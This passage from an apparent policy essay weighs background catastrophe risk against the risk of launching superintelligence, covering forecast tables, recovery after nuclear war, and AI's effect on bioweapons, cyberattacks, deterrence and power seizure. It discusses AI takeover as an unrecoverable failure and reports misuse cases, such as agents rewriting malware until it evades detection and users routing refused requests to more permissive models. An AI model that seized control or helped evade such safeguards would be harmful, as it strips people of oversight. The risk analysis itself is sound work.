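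More recent surveys cover smaller outbreaks. In 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That figure excludes the extra risk the experts expected if AI reached certain further capabilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked in 2026 about the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned of a trial in which AI had not helped novices with laboratory work. COVID-19 killed more than 25 million people by Ord's estimate and did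 not come close to ending civilization, so these figures describe much smaller disasters than those that matter for λ.

### Annual rates

Ord's table gives his personal estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Ord drew on the evidence in the rest of the book, but he meant the figures to show only the right order of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post by the EA Forum user MichaelA, calls even this range surprisingly narrow, because the order of magnitude is uncertain for many of these dangers.

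To compare estimates over different periods, convert a probability P over T years into a constant annual rate:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 cover 78 years, so the nuclear experts' 8% chance of catastrophe becomes 1 − 0.92^(1/78), or about 0.11% a year. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates. The threshold for mass death is at least 10 million deaths in Williams and colleagues' estimates, more than 100,000 in the 2025 epidemic survey, and more than 10% of humanity in the tournament. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe.

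| Hazard | Source | Mass death per year | Extinction or existential catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | – | below 0.00012% |
| Natural disasters | Ord | – | 0.0001% |
| Natural disasters | Tournament | superforecasters 0.0006% | superforecasters 0.00006% |
| Nuclear weapons | Williams and colleagues | experts 0.25%, superforecasters 0.05% | – |
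| Nuclear weapons | Tournament | experts 0.11%, superforecasters 0.05% | experts 0.007%, superforecasters 0.0009% |
| Nuclear weapons | Ord | – | 0.001% |
| Natural pandemics | Tournament | experts 0.011%, superforecasters 0.013% | experts 0.0001%, superforecasters 0.00002% |
| Natural pandemics | Ord | – | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemics | Tournament | experts 0.04%, superforecasters 0.01% | experts 0.013%, superforecasters 0.0001% |
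| Engineered pandemics | Ord | – | 0.034% |
| Human-caused epidemics | Forecasting Research Institute | experts 0.3% | – |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | Ord | – | 0.002% |
| Other and unforeseen man-made risks | Ord | – | 0.054% |
| Sum of the rows above | Tournament | experts 0.16%, superforecasters 0.08% | experts 0.02%, superforecasters 0.001% |
| Sum of the rows above | Ord | – | 0.09% |

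The 0.1% annual hazard in the earlier examples is close to Ord's total, and all of these estimates are well below 1%. How much of the mass-death column to include in λ depends on whether civilization would recover.

More than half of Ord's total comes from unforeseen dangers and those the table groups as "other". The "other" group includes nanotechnology, dangerous experiments and dystopias. Superintelligence might not prevent all of these, and could even help a government make a dystopia permanent, so the part of the total that counts towards λ may be smaller than 0.09%.

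The superforecasters may also have left room for unlisted dangers. Hadshar's comparison of the tournament's forecasts with Ord's gives the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 as 1%. Their median for AI was 0.38%, and their medians for the other named risks add up to 0.09%, which leaves a gap of 0.53 percentage points. The gap may not reflect other dangers, because medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total. If all of it did, the superforecasters' non-AI extinction risk would be about 0.008% a year instead of 0.001%.

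Ord's total is about 80 times the superforecasters' sum, but the best launch dates are much closer together because the wait depends on the logarithm of λ. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 31 years using Ord's figure, 46 years using the experts' and about 75 years using the superforecasters'. Waiting decades is therefore best under all three figures if safety research can keep reducing launch risk at that pace, which is much less certain than a low background hazard.

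### Why the figures are weak

No one can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases, because there are none. The nuclear record is also subject to survivorship bias, since no one would be here to study it if a nuclear war had killed everyone. But people would still be here to record a war that left survivors, so the absence of any large nuclear war since 1945 is evidence against a very high rate of such wars. It is little evidence about what share of them would cause extinction.

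Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended with a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, including from AI, and the median superforecaster with 1%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons, but their nuclear estimates still differed by a factor of seven.

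Past accuracy does not show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them, and individuals' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Median forecasts were much more accurate than those of typical individuals, which is a reason to use medians here, but the questions covered only a few years.

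People also find it hard to think about very small probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) found that 10 of 161 participants put the risk of nuclear extinction at exactly zero. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was 0.02%, four million times the lowest.

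### The Great Filter

The case for a much higher hazard comes from Kenzi Amodei, who argues that the empty sky may mean that something usually destroys civilizations like ours. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes civilizations that spread through space so rare. If one in a trillion of the 10²² detectable stars produced a civilization like ours, there would have been ten billion such civilizations, and almost none of them can have spread visibly.

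If only one civilization in a million survived for a thousand years after reaching our stage, the average hazard would be 1.4% a year, about 15 times Ord's total. If safety research cut the launch risk by 10% a year, the break-even risk would then be 12%. Humans have survived natural disasters for so long that these could hardly be the cause, so the danger would have to come from something that civilizations do or invent.

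The main reply is that civilizations like ours may arise extremely rarely. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes this case by accounting for how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Suppose it is equally likely that life starts on one planet in a thousand or on one in 10³⁰. On average, the universe would be full of life, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. Seeing no sign of other life is then no great surprise, and the natural conclusion is that life is rare.

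The empty sky still gives some reason to worry. Suppose that, before looking, someone gives a 50% chance that civilizations are too rare for us to see any others and, independently, a 1% chance that nearly all civilizations destroy themselves. Either would explain an empty sky, so seeing one raises the probability of near-universal self-destruction from 1% to about 2%. If self-destruction meant a hazard of 1.4% a year, that 2% probability would add about 0.03% a year to λ, roughly as much as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

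Some philosophers think the probability should rise much further, because people should favor theories on which more observers like themselves exist. This would give a universe with ten billion civilizations at our stage a huge advantage over a universe with one, and the filter would almost certainly lie ahead of us. Bostrom objects that this rule would make people nearly certain of any theory that implied enough observers, however weak the physical evidence for it.

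Even if a filter lies ahead, it is a doubtful reason to hurry. Some of those ten billion civilizations would surely have built superintelligence early, and if it had made them safe, a few should have spread far enough for us to see. We may see none because nearly all of them perished before they could build it. But if superintelligence is now only years away, our civilization has already survived most of the period in which that would have happened. The other possibility is that superintelligence does not remove the danger, in which case the danger does not belong in λ.

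## Catastrophes that civilization could recover from

A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it might barely change civilization's chance of lasting. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the death of everyone would be a far greater loss than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that anyone who accepts this argument needs to know how likely survivors are to rebuild.

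Let V be the chance that civilization eventually reaches lasting safety if no disaster happens, and V′ the chance if one does. The weight of the disaster, compared with extinction, is

1 − V′/V.

Extinction has a weight of 100%. If survivors of a war would rebuild in 98% of cases, and would then have the same prospects as before, the war has a weight of 2%. The war's contribution to the background hazard, λ, is its weight multiplied by its yearly chance. A 1% yearly chance of such a war adds only 0.02 percentage points to λ.

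### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill more people through hunger than through the explosions. In a nuclear winter, soot could stay in the stratosphere for years, above the rain that would wash it out. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reviews the research, including a 2022 study that combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. In that study's largest war, 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the calories from crops fall by about 90% within four years. The explosions kill 360 million people, and by the end of the second year another 5.3 billion have no food, out of a population of 6.7 billion. In the smallest war, 100 warheads kill 27 million people directly and leave 255 million without food.

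Even the largest war leaves about a billion people alive, and the study pessimistically assumes that international food trade stops completely and nobody switches to hardier crops or develops new foods. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) modeled the same amount of soot with and without trade. According to Jehn, this research suggests that trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. People could grow seaweed, build greenhouses and produce protein from microbes in tanks. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops would supply only 29% of the energy its people need in a severe nuclear winter, but that wheat and carrots grown on 38% of its cropland could feed everyone a reduced diet.

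Trade might collapse when people needed it most. In *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found that many countries could lose between half and all of their food imports. The 2022 study also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make the famine worse.

Scientists disagree even more about the soot. Jehn notes that estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from too low for a nuclear winter to high enough to guarantee one. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) largely avoids taking sides. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number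 in the worst case above.

The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who worked on the 2022 study, gave a lecture on these uncertainties in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives estimated deaths ranging from zero to everyone on Earth. It adds that environmental change and social breakdown could bring the toll close to the upper end.

### Whether the survivors would last

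Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. Rodriguez judged extinction within a generation very unlikely if 90% of people died, even with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She still thought it fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess was that extinction would become more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

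Leftover food and goods would give survivors between one and ten years to learn how to live without industry. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom could already feed themselves. A population of somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people would be enough to avoid dangerous inbreeding. Some ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

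Rodriguez also uses a calculation to show how hard it would be to kill everyone. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%.

This works only if the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a drought or disease that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez recognizes this problem but thinks most failures would be local. A nuclear winter, for instance, would harm the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern.

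Past expeditions are a reason for caution. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died in a region where the Inuit had lived for millennia. They were fit and well supplied but didn't know how to hunt there. Subsistence farmers have such local knowledge, but a nuclear winter could make much of it useless by changing the climate.

### Whether they would rebuild

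European civilization recovered from the Black Death, which killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's people. Some historians even think the labor shortages and higher wages that followed helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. But the plague left buildings and fields intact, and most Europeans already worked on the land. A modern society that lost half its people might have more trouble recovering, because it would have to keep its power stations and factories running.

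Many societies have collapsed and never recovered. Humanity went on because other societies were doing better, but a global collapse would leave fewer places from which to relearn lost skills.

Rodriguez examined the chances of rebuilding in a draft written in 2019 and 2020 and posted in 2022. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world once the climate became stable, so she expected survivors to farm again. Industry was harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing, while others think that Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded invention.

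Rodriguez's best guess was that a farming society would need 10,000 years to industrialize if history ran again. She then assumed that books, tools and surviving knowledge would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, which gave a range of 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years. Extinction would be unlikely even over 33,000 years at the natural rate she used, one in 870,000 a year, and she put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

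Those odds are too optimistic to use as they stand. They are the chance that nature doesn't destroy humanity before it recovers, assuming that it would eventually recover. A small, scattered population might also be easier to wipe out than the population whose survival was used to estimate the extinction rate. Rodriguez posted the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong, and she had come to think lasting stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

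William MacAskill, another philosopher, advised Rodriguez on her research and reached a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it might take centuries. He was less worried about climate change. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that severe warming would do terrible harm in the tropics but is unlikely to cause civilization to collapse, because richer and cooler countries could adapt. This doesn't answer Rodriguez's worry, since a society rebuilding after a war would be neither rich nor technologically advanced, and warming that is bearable today could still block its recovery.

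Depleted fossil fuels could also block recovery. The first industrial societies burned coal that was easy to reach, and much of that coal is gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch, warned in an essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* that it is easy to underestimate our dependence on these fuels. MacAskill wants to leave accessible coal in the ground partly for this reason. Clover (2022), in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, expects many readers to find this argument absurd or too abstract. Survivors would have other resources, including charcoal and huge quantities of refined metal in the ruins. They would also still have some accessible coal if the collapse came within the next few decades, so depletion would be a bigger obstacle after a later collapse.

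Lost knowledge would probably slow a recovery rather than prevent it. Libraries and machines would outlast the people who knew how to use them, and survivors could learn even from a broken engine that engines are possible. Rodriguez thought the danger would grow once everyone who remembered the old world had died. Survivors would need to restore some industry within a lifetime, or their descendants would have to rely on books.

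A rebuilt civilization would also have to live through the dangerous period again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would again face the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers. If each pass through that century carried a 5% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, the chance of surviving fourteen passes would be below 50%.

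The prospects of the rebuilt civilization can matter more than the chance of rebuilding. If 98% of wars led to recovery but each rebuilt world had a 20% lower chance of reaching safety, the weight of a war would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22%. Nobody knows whether a second attempt would go worse. *Update on civilizational collapse research* (Ladish, 2020) leaves open whether a recovered civilization would face more or less existential risk. It would have fewer resources but would know how its predecessor fell.

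### How a war could change the AI transition

Even a war that left industry intact could make it less likely that superintelligence is launched safely. It could leave governments so afraid of one another that they raced to build powerful AI and refused to share safety research or accept inspections. The National Academies list mass displacement and curtailed civil liberties among the possible effects of a nuclear war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in food, water and power that overwhelm governments. Emergency rule might then become permanent, and a global tyranny that controlled the first superintelligence could be impossible to overthrow.

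The effects could also be good. A war that wrecked chip factories would delay powerful AI, and the shock might persuade governments to cooperate. World War II led to both the United Nations and the nuclear arms race, which shows how hard it would be to predict whether the good effects would outweigh the bad. Extra time would help only if safety research continued and developers would otherwise have launched AI before the best date.

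A major war that has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 2% chance of preventing recovery adds 0.02% a year to λ, as before. Suppose that when civilization recovers, the launch risk is five percentage points higher than it would have been without the war. The indirect danger is then 1% × 98% × 5%, or about 0.05% a year, and the total is about 0.07%. If the launch would otherwise have had a 20% risk, the indirect part rises to 0.06%, because losing five points from an 80% chance of success is a relative loss of more than 6%.

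The table shows how much the treatment of recovery affects the best launch date under Binder's rule. War is the only background hazard, the launch risk starts at 20%, and safety research reduces it by 10% a year.

| Assumed effect of a major war | Addition to λ per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization never recovers | 1% | 8 years |
| 2% chance of no recovery, and a rebuilt world with a 20% lower chance of reaching safety | 0.22% | 22 years |
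| 2% chance of no recovery, and otherwise a launch risk five points higher | 0.07% | 34 years |
| 2% chance of no recovery, with no indirect effect | 0.02% | 46 years |

The 2022 forecasting tournament gives the 2% some support. The superforecasters' median probability of nuclear extinction was about 2% of their median probability of a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. For the nuclear experts, the ratio was about 7%. These figures leave out wars that people survive without ever rebuilding, so the chance of no recovery should be somewhat higher.

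The five points are a guess, and even their sign is uncertain. If a war made the eventual launch two points safer, perhaps by frightening governments into cooperating, this would cancel the 2% chance of no recovery, and the war would add nothing to λ. A calculation about long-run survival does not count the enormous number of people the war would still kill.

Smaller wars could matter in the same way. A conventional war over Taiwan would have almost no chance of ending civilization directly, but it could destroy much of the world's capacity to make advanced chips and end cooperation between the United States and China. Estimates of λ based only on extinction forecasts leave out this damage, and estimates based on mass death can miss it too, because distrust doesn't depend on the number of people killed.

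### Which AI failures are recoverable

Recoverable AI failures should get the same discount, or the comparison will be biased towards waiting. People could recover from a cyberattack by AI agents that shut down power grids, or from an attempted takeover that they defeated. An engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would leave far more people alive than Rodriguez thought humanity needed to continue.

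Suppose that a launch has a 20% chance of going badly, but that in a quarter of those cases people regain control and later try again with an 80% chance of success. The launch risk to use in the rule is then 16%, which is the 15% chance that people never regain control plus the 1% chance that they regain it but fail on the second try.

A takeover by superintelligence would be much harder to recover from than a nuclear war. Soot would fall out of the atmosphere on its own, but a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors. The calculation with 800 separate groups would not apply, because a single opponent could threaten all of them at once. Rodriguez's arguments about recovery from war are therefore little reason to expect recovery from a failed launch of superintelligence.

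Civilization could not recover from a permanent loss of human control, even if people survived, but it is hard to tell whether a particular loss would be permanent. Human dictatorships have fallen when rulers died, when their supporters turned on one another, or when foreign armies invaded. An AI need not grow old, and if it controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to invade. People would have a better chance of regaining control if the AI still depended on them to run power stations and factories, but a superintelligence might not need human workers for long.

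Such a future might still be worth something to the people living in it. Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes whether humanity survives from how good its future is if it does. In one of its examples, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would achieve only 10% of the value of the best possible future if it survived. Removing all risk of extinction would then gain 2% of that value, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72%. If an AI kept people comfortable but powerless forever, humanity could therefore avoid extinction and still lose most of the future's possible value. How close this outcome's weight should be to 1 depends on how much of that value requires people to be in charge.

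All these discounts depend on counting future generations. In the largest war in the 2022 study, explosions and famine kill about 85% of the population. Someone alive today who cares only about living through such a war should give it a weight of about 85%, since a recovery centuries later would not help the people the war killed. The discount for recoverability therefore mostly disappears on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist.

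## Danger from powerful AI short of superintelligence

The calculations so far have mostly held the background hazard, λ, constant until superintelligence arrives, but AI may raise λ before then. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon can't necessarily protect anyone from that weapon, and it can't end the rivalry between nuclear powers. The interim period is when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous but cannot yet end other risks. The longer this period lasts, the more risk accumulates before a launch.

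Bostrom thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AI reaches human level, they will probably rise. New medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people, which takes years, while a new bioweapon or a major war could kill many people quickly. His argument is about people alive today, but λ depends on whether AI raises the chance of a catastrophe that civilization can't recover from.

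### Biological weapons

AI models already do better than most experts on written tests. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models can pass some of this ability on to novices. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on several of the tests.

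Laboratory work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless one. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the procedures.

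In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

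Many participants failed at a step that takes no manual skill, though some people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Before assembling DNA in the lab, participants had to pick the right fragments from a set of 17. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 27 used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. Among the 29 who got both right, 12 succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help.

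AI companies have become less confident too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to help a skilled person with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. It describes five cases of scientists using its model Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. One planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Safety filters kept this work off the stronger models, and the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm. The cases are evidence that people doing risky research want AI's help, but they are not evidence of an attack.

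Forecasters expect the risk to rise if AI improves. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but raised it to 1.5% if AI gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by a single person. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack.

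Civilization would survive most such epidemics. But if AI also made the worst pandemics five times as likely, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics would rise from 0.034% to 0.17% a year, adding 0.14 percentage points to λ. The biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament gave a lower estimate, and multiplying it by five would add only 0.05 points. On the superforecasters' figures, the addition would be negligible.

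A fivefold increase may be the wrong assumption for the worst cases. A pathogen that could end civilization would probably have to be newly designed by skilled people, and a trial with novices reveals little about that danger. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before.

### Cyberattacks

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to find and fix flaws in important software. Within weeks, the organizations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious and confirmed that 91% were real.

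Fixing the flaws took longer. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. Anthropic described this as an "interim period" with new risks, because attackers with similar models could find the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

The backlog then grew. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws from all sources passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. It also reports that hurried patching may have caused outages at the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. The security firm VulnCheck is more skeptical of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing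 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, with 217 marked as fixed. Attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic.

Criminals and spies have already done damage with AI. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the code until it escaped detection. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Suspected members of a criminal collective took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Both groups used models weaker than Mythos.

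Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, there is no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The danger is that someone else's model will find the same weaknesses before banks and governments have switched to the newer standards.

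Humanity would probably recover from even a terrible cyberattack, so the attack would add little to λ directly. It could add more by making other dangers worse. An intruder in a missile-warning system could start a war by accident. A thief who copied an advanced AI model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

### Nuclear deterrence and faster decisions

Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's belief that the other could still strike back after a surprise attack. Submarines and mobile launchers make retaliation possible because they are hard to find. If AI could locate them by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals, their owner might decide in a crisis to fire first rather than risk losing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) lists weaker deterrence among the dangers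 of AI that remains a tool under human control. The paper gives no evidence that this has happened, though a government that could track its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

The evidence about conventional weapons is better. Anthropic found six weapons-related operations among its users, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A Chinese defense researcher used Claude to build software that ranks an enemy's radars, missile batteries and command posts in the order they should be disabled, and partway through made 12 sites in Taiwan the default targets. Russian freelancers wrote software for a drone swarm that could choose a human target and detonate without anyone's approval, although they tested it only in simulation and on circuit boards. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In Anthropic's tests, models have also steadily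 improved at simulated targeting and weapons engineering.

None of the six operations involved nuclear weapons, but conventional tools can affect nuclear risk. A country that suddenly lost its radars and command posts might think a nuclear strike was coming. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, so software that made an invasion look easier could raise that risk.

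AI also speeds up decisions. Petrov prevented a possible disaster in 1983 because he had time to doubt the warning on his screen and was willing to do so. An officer who has come to trust a machine's judgment might not doubt such a warning. But a system that spots false alarms within seconds would leave leaders more time to think. The effect depends on whether governments use the minutes they save to check the warning or to strike sooner.

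In the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of a major war added 0.07 percentage points to λ, mostly because a war could make the eventual AI launch riskier. If AI doubled the chance of war, λ would rise by another 0.07 percentage points.

### Seizure of power

Anyone who takes over a country by force needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and coups have failed because too many of them refused. AI that could watch a population, run government offices and fly armed drones would reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. Scher and colleagues warn that using AI for surveillance, propaganda and repression could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Anthropic has already found that those misusing its models include state propaganda institutions and people building systems to identify and monitor dissidents. These are ways of keeping power, and there is much less evidence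 about whether AI helps anyone seize it.

Civilization might never recover from a successful seizure of power. But if the AI fell short of superintelligence, tyrannies could still end in some of the usual ways, because rulers would still grow old and foreign rivals would still exist. If such a seizure had a 0.1% chance each year and half of the resulting regimes lasted forever, this would add 0.05 percentage points to λ, though both inputs are guesses. Some of this danger may not belong in λ, since superintelligence could also entrench a tyranny.

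### How a rising hazard moves the launch date

Adding the risks from pandemics, war and tyranny raises the annual hazard λ from 0.1% to about 0.36%. This assumes AI makes the worst engineered pandemics five times as likely. For λ to reach 0.5%, AI would have to make them about nine times as likely. A λ of 0.5% is therefore pessimistic, and the superforecasters' pandemic estimates imply a much smaller rise.

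The table applies Binder's rule to these hazards. The launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. In the last row, the hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years.

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk at the best date | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.36% | 3.5% | 17 years | 91% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years | 89% |
| 0.1%, doubling every five years | 5.6% | 13 years | 91% |

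A fivefold rise in the hazard raises the break-even risk from about 1% to about 5% and halves the best wait. Ignoring a rise can be much worse than launching a little too early. Waiting 30 years would be best if the hazard stayed at today's level. If it doubled every five years instead, that wait would give a 63% chance of success, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

If the hazard only rises, developers can safely apply the rule using the hazard's current value, because each later year of waiting would be less worthwhile than this one. If the hazard will later fall, as in the earlier example of a five-year crisis, it may be better to wait until it does.

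The length of the interim period matters too. An extra 0.4 percentage points of annual hazard would lower the chance of survival by less than 1% over two years, but by 11% over thirty. Exposure falls only if less time passes between dangerous AI and a superintelligence that can end the danger, so reaching dangerous AI sooner doesn't help in itself.

### Halting below the dangerous level or at it

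A halt that begins before AI becomes dangerous keeps λ near its old level, while a later halt leaves the world exposed to dangerous AI for as long as it lasts. Bostrom lists this exposure among the possible harms of a pause. But a later halt also lets safety researchers study more advanced systems, so they may learn faster.

In Binder's model, the best achievable chance of success for a given starting launch risk depends only on the ratio of λ to s, the rate of safety progress. If λ is five times higher during a halt at the dangerous level, safety research has to go five times as fast to compensate. It would have to cut the launch risk by about 40% a year instead of 10%, and the best wait would then be six years instead of 30. This comparison makes the earlier halt look slightly better than it is, because developers would still have to pass through the interim period when that halt ended.

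It is already too late to halt AI development before models become dangerous for cyberattacks, because some models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. The evidence doesn't settle whether AI has reached the dangerous level for biological weapons.

Either kind of halt becomes harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10²². They acknowledge that better algorithms make models trained under a fixed limit more capable over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained at the limit ten years from now would match one that takes about a thousand times as much computation today. They would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company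 would catch up in about six months.

Open-weight models further weaken a halt. Anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies, so people could keep using them and finding new applications after training stopped. Users already switch models when one company blocks them. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists sent the requests Claude would refuse to a more permissive model, and the Chinese researcher with the targeting software also ran a model on a private network. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous models run on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control them. AI capabilities could therefore reach a dangerous level during a halt that started below it, even if everyone obeyed the limit on training.

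### Whether defenses can keep up

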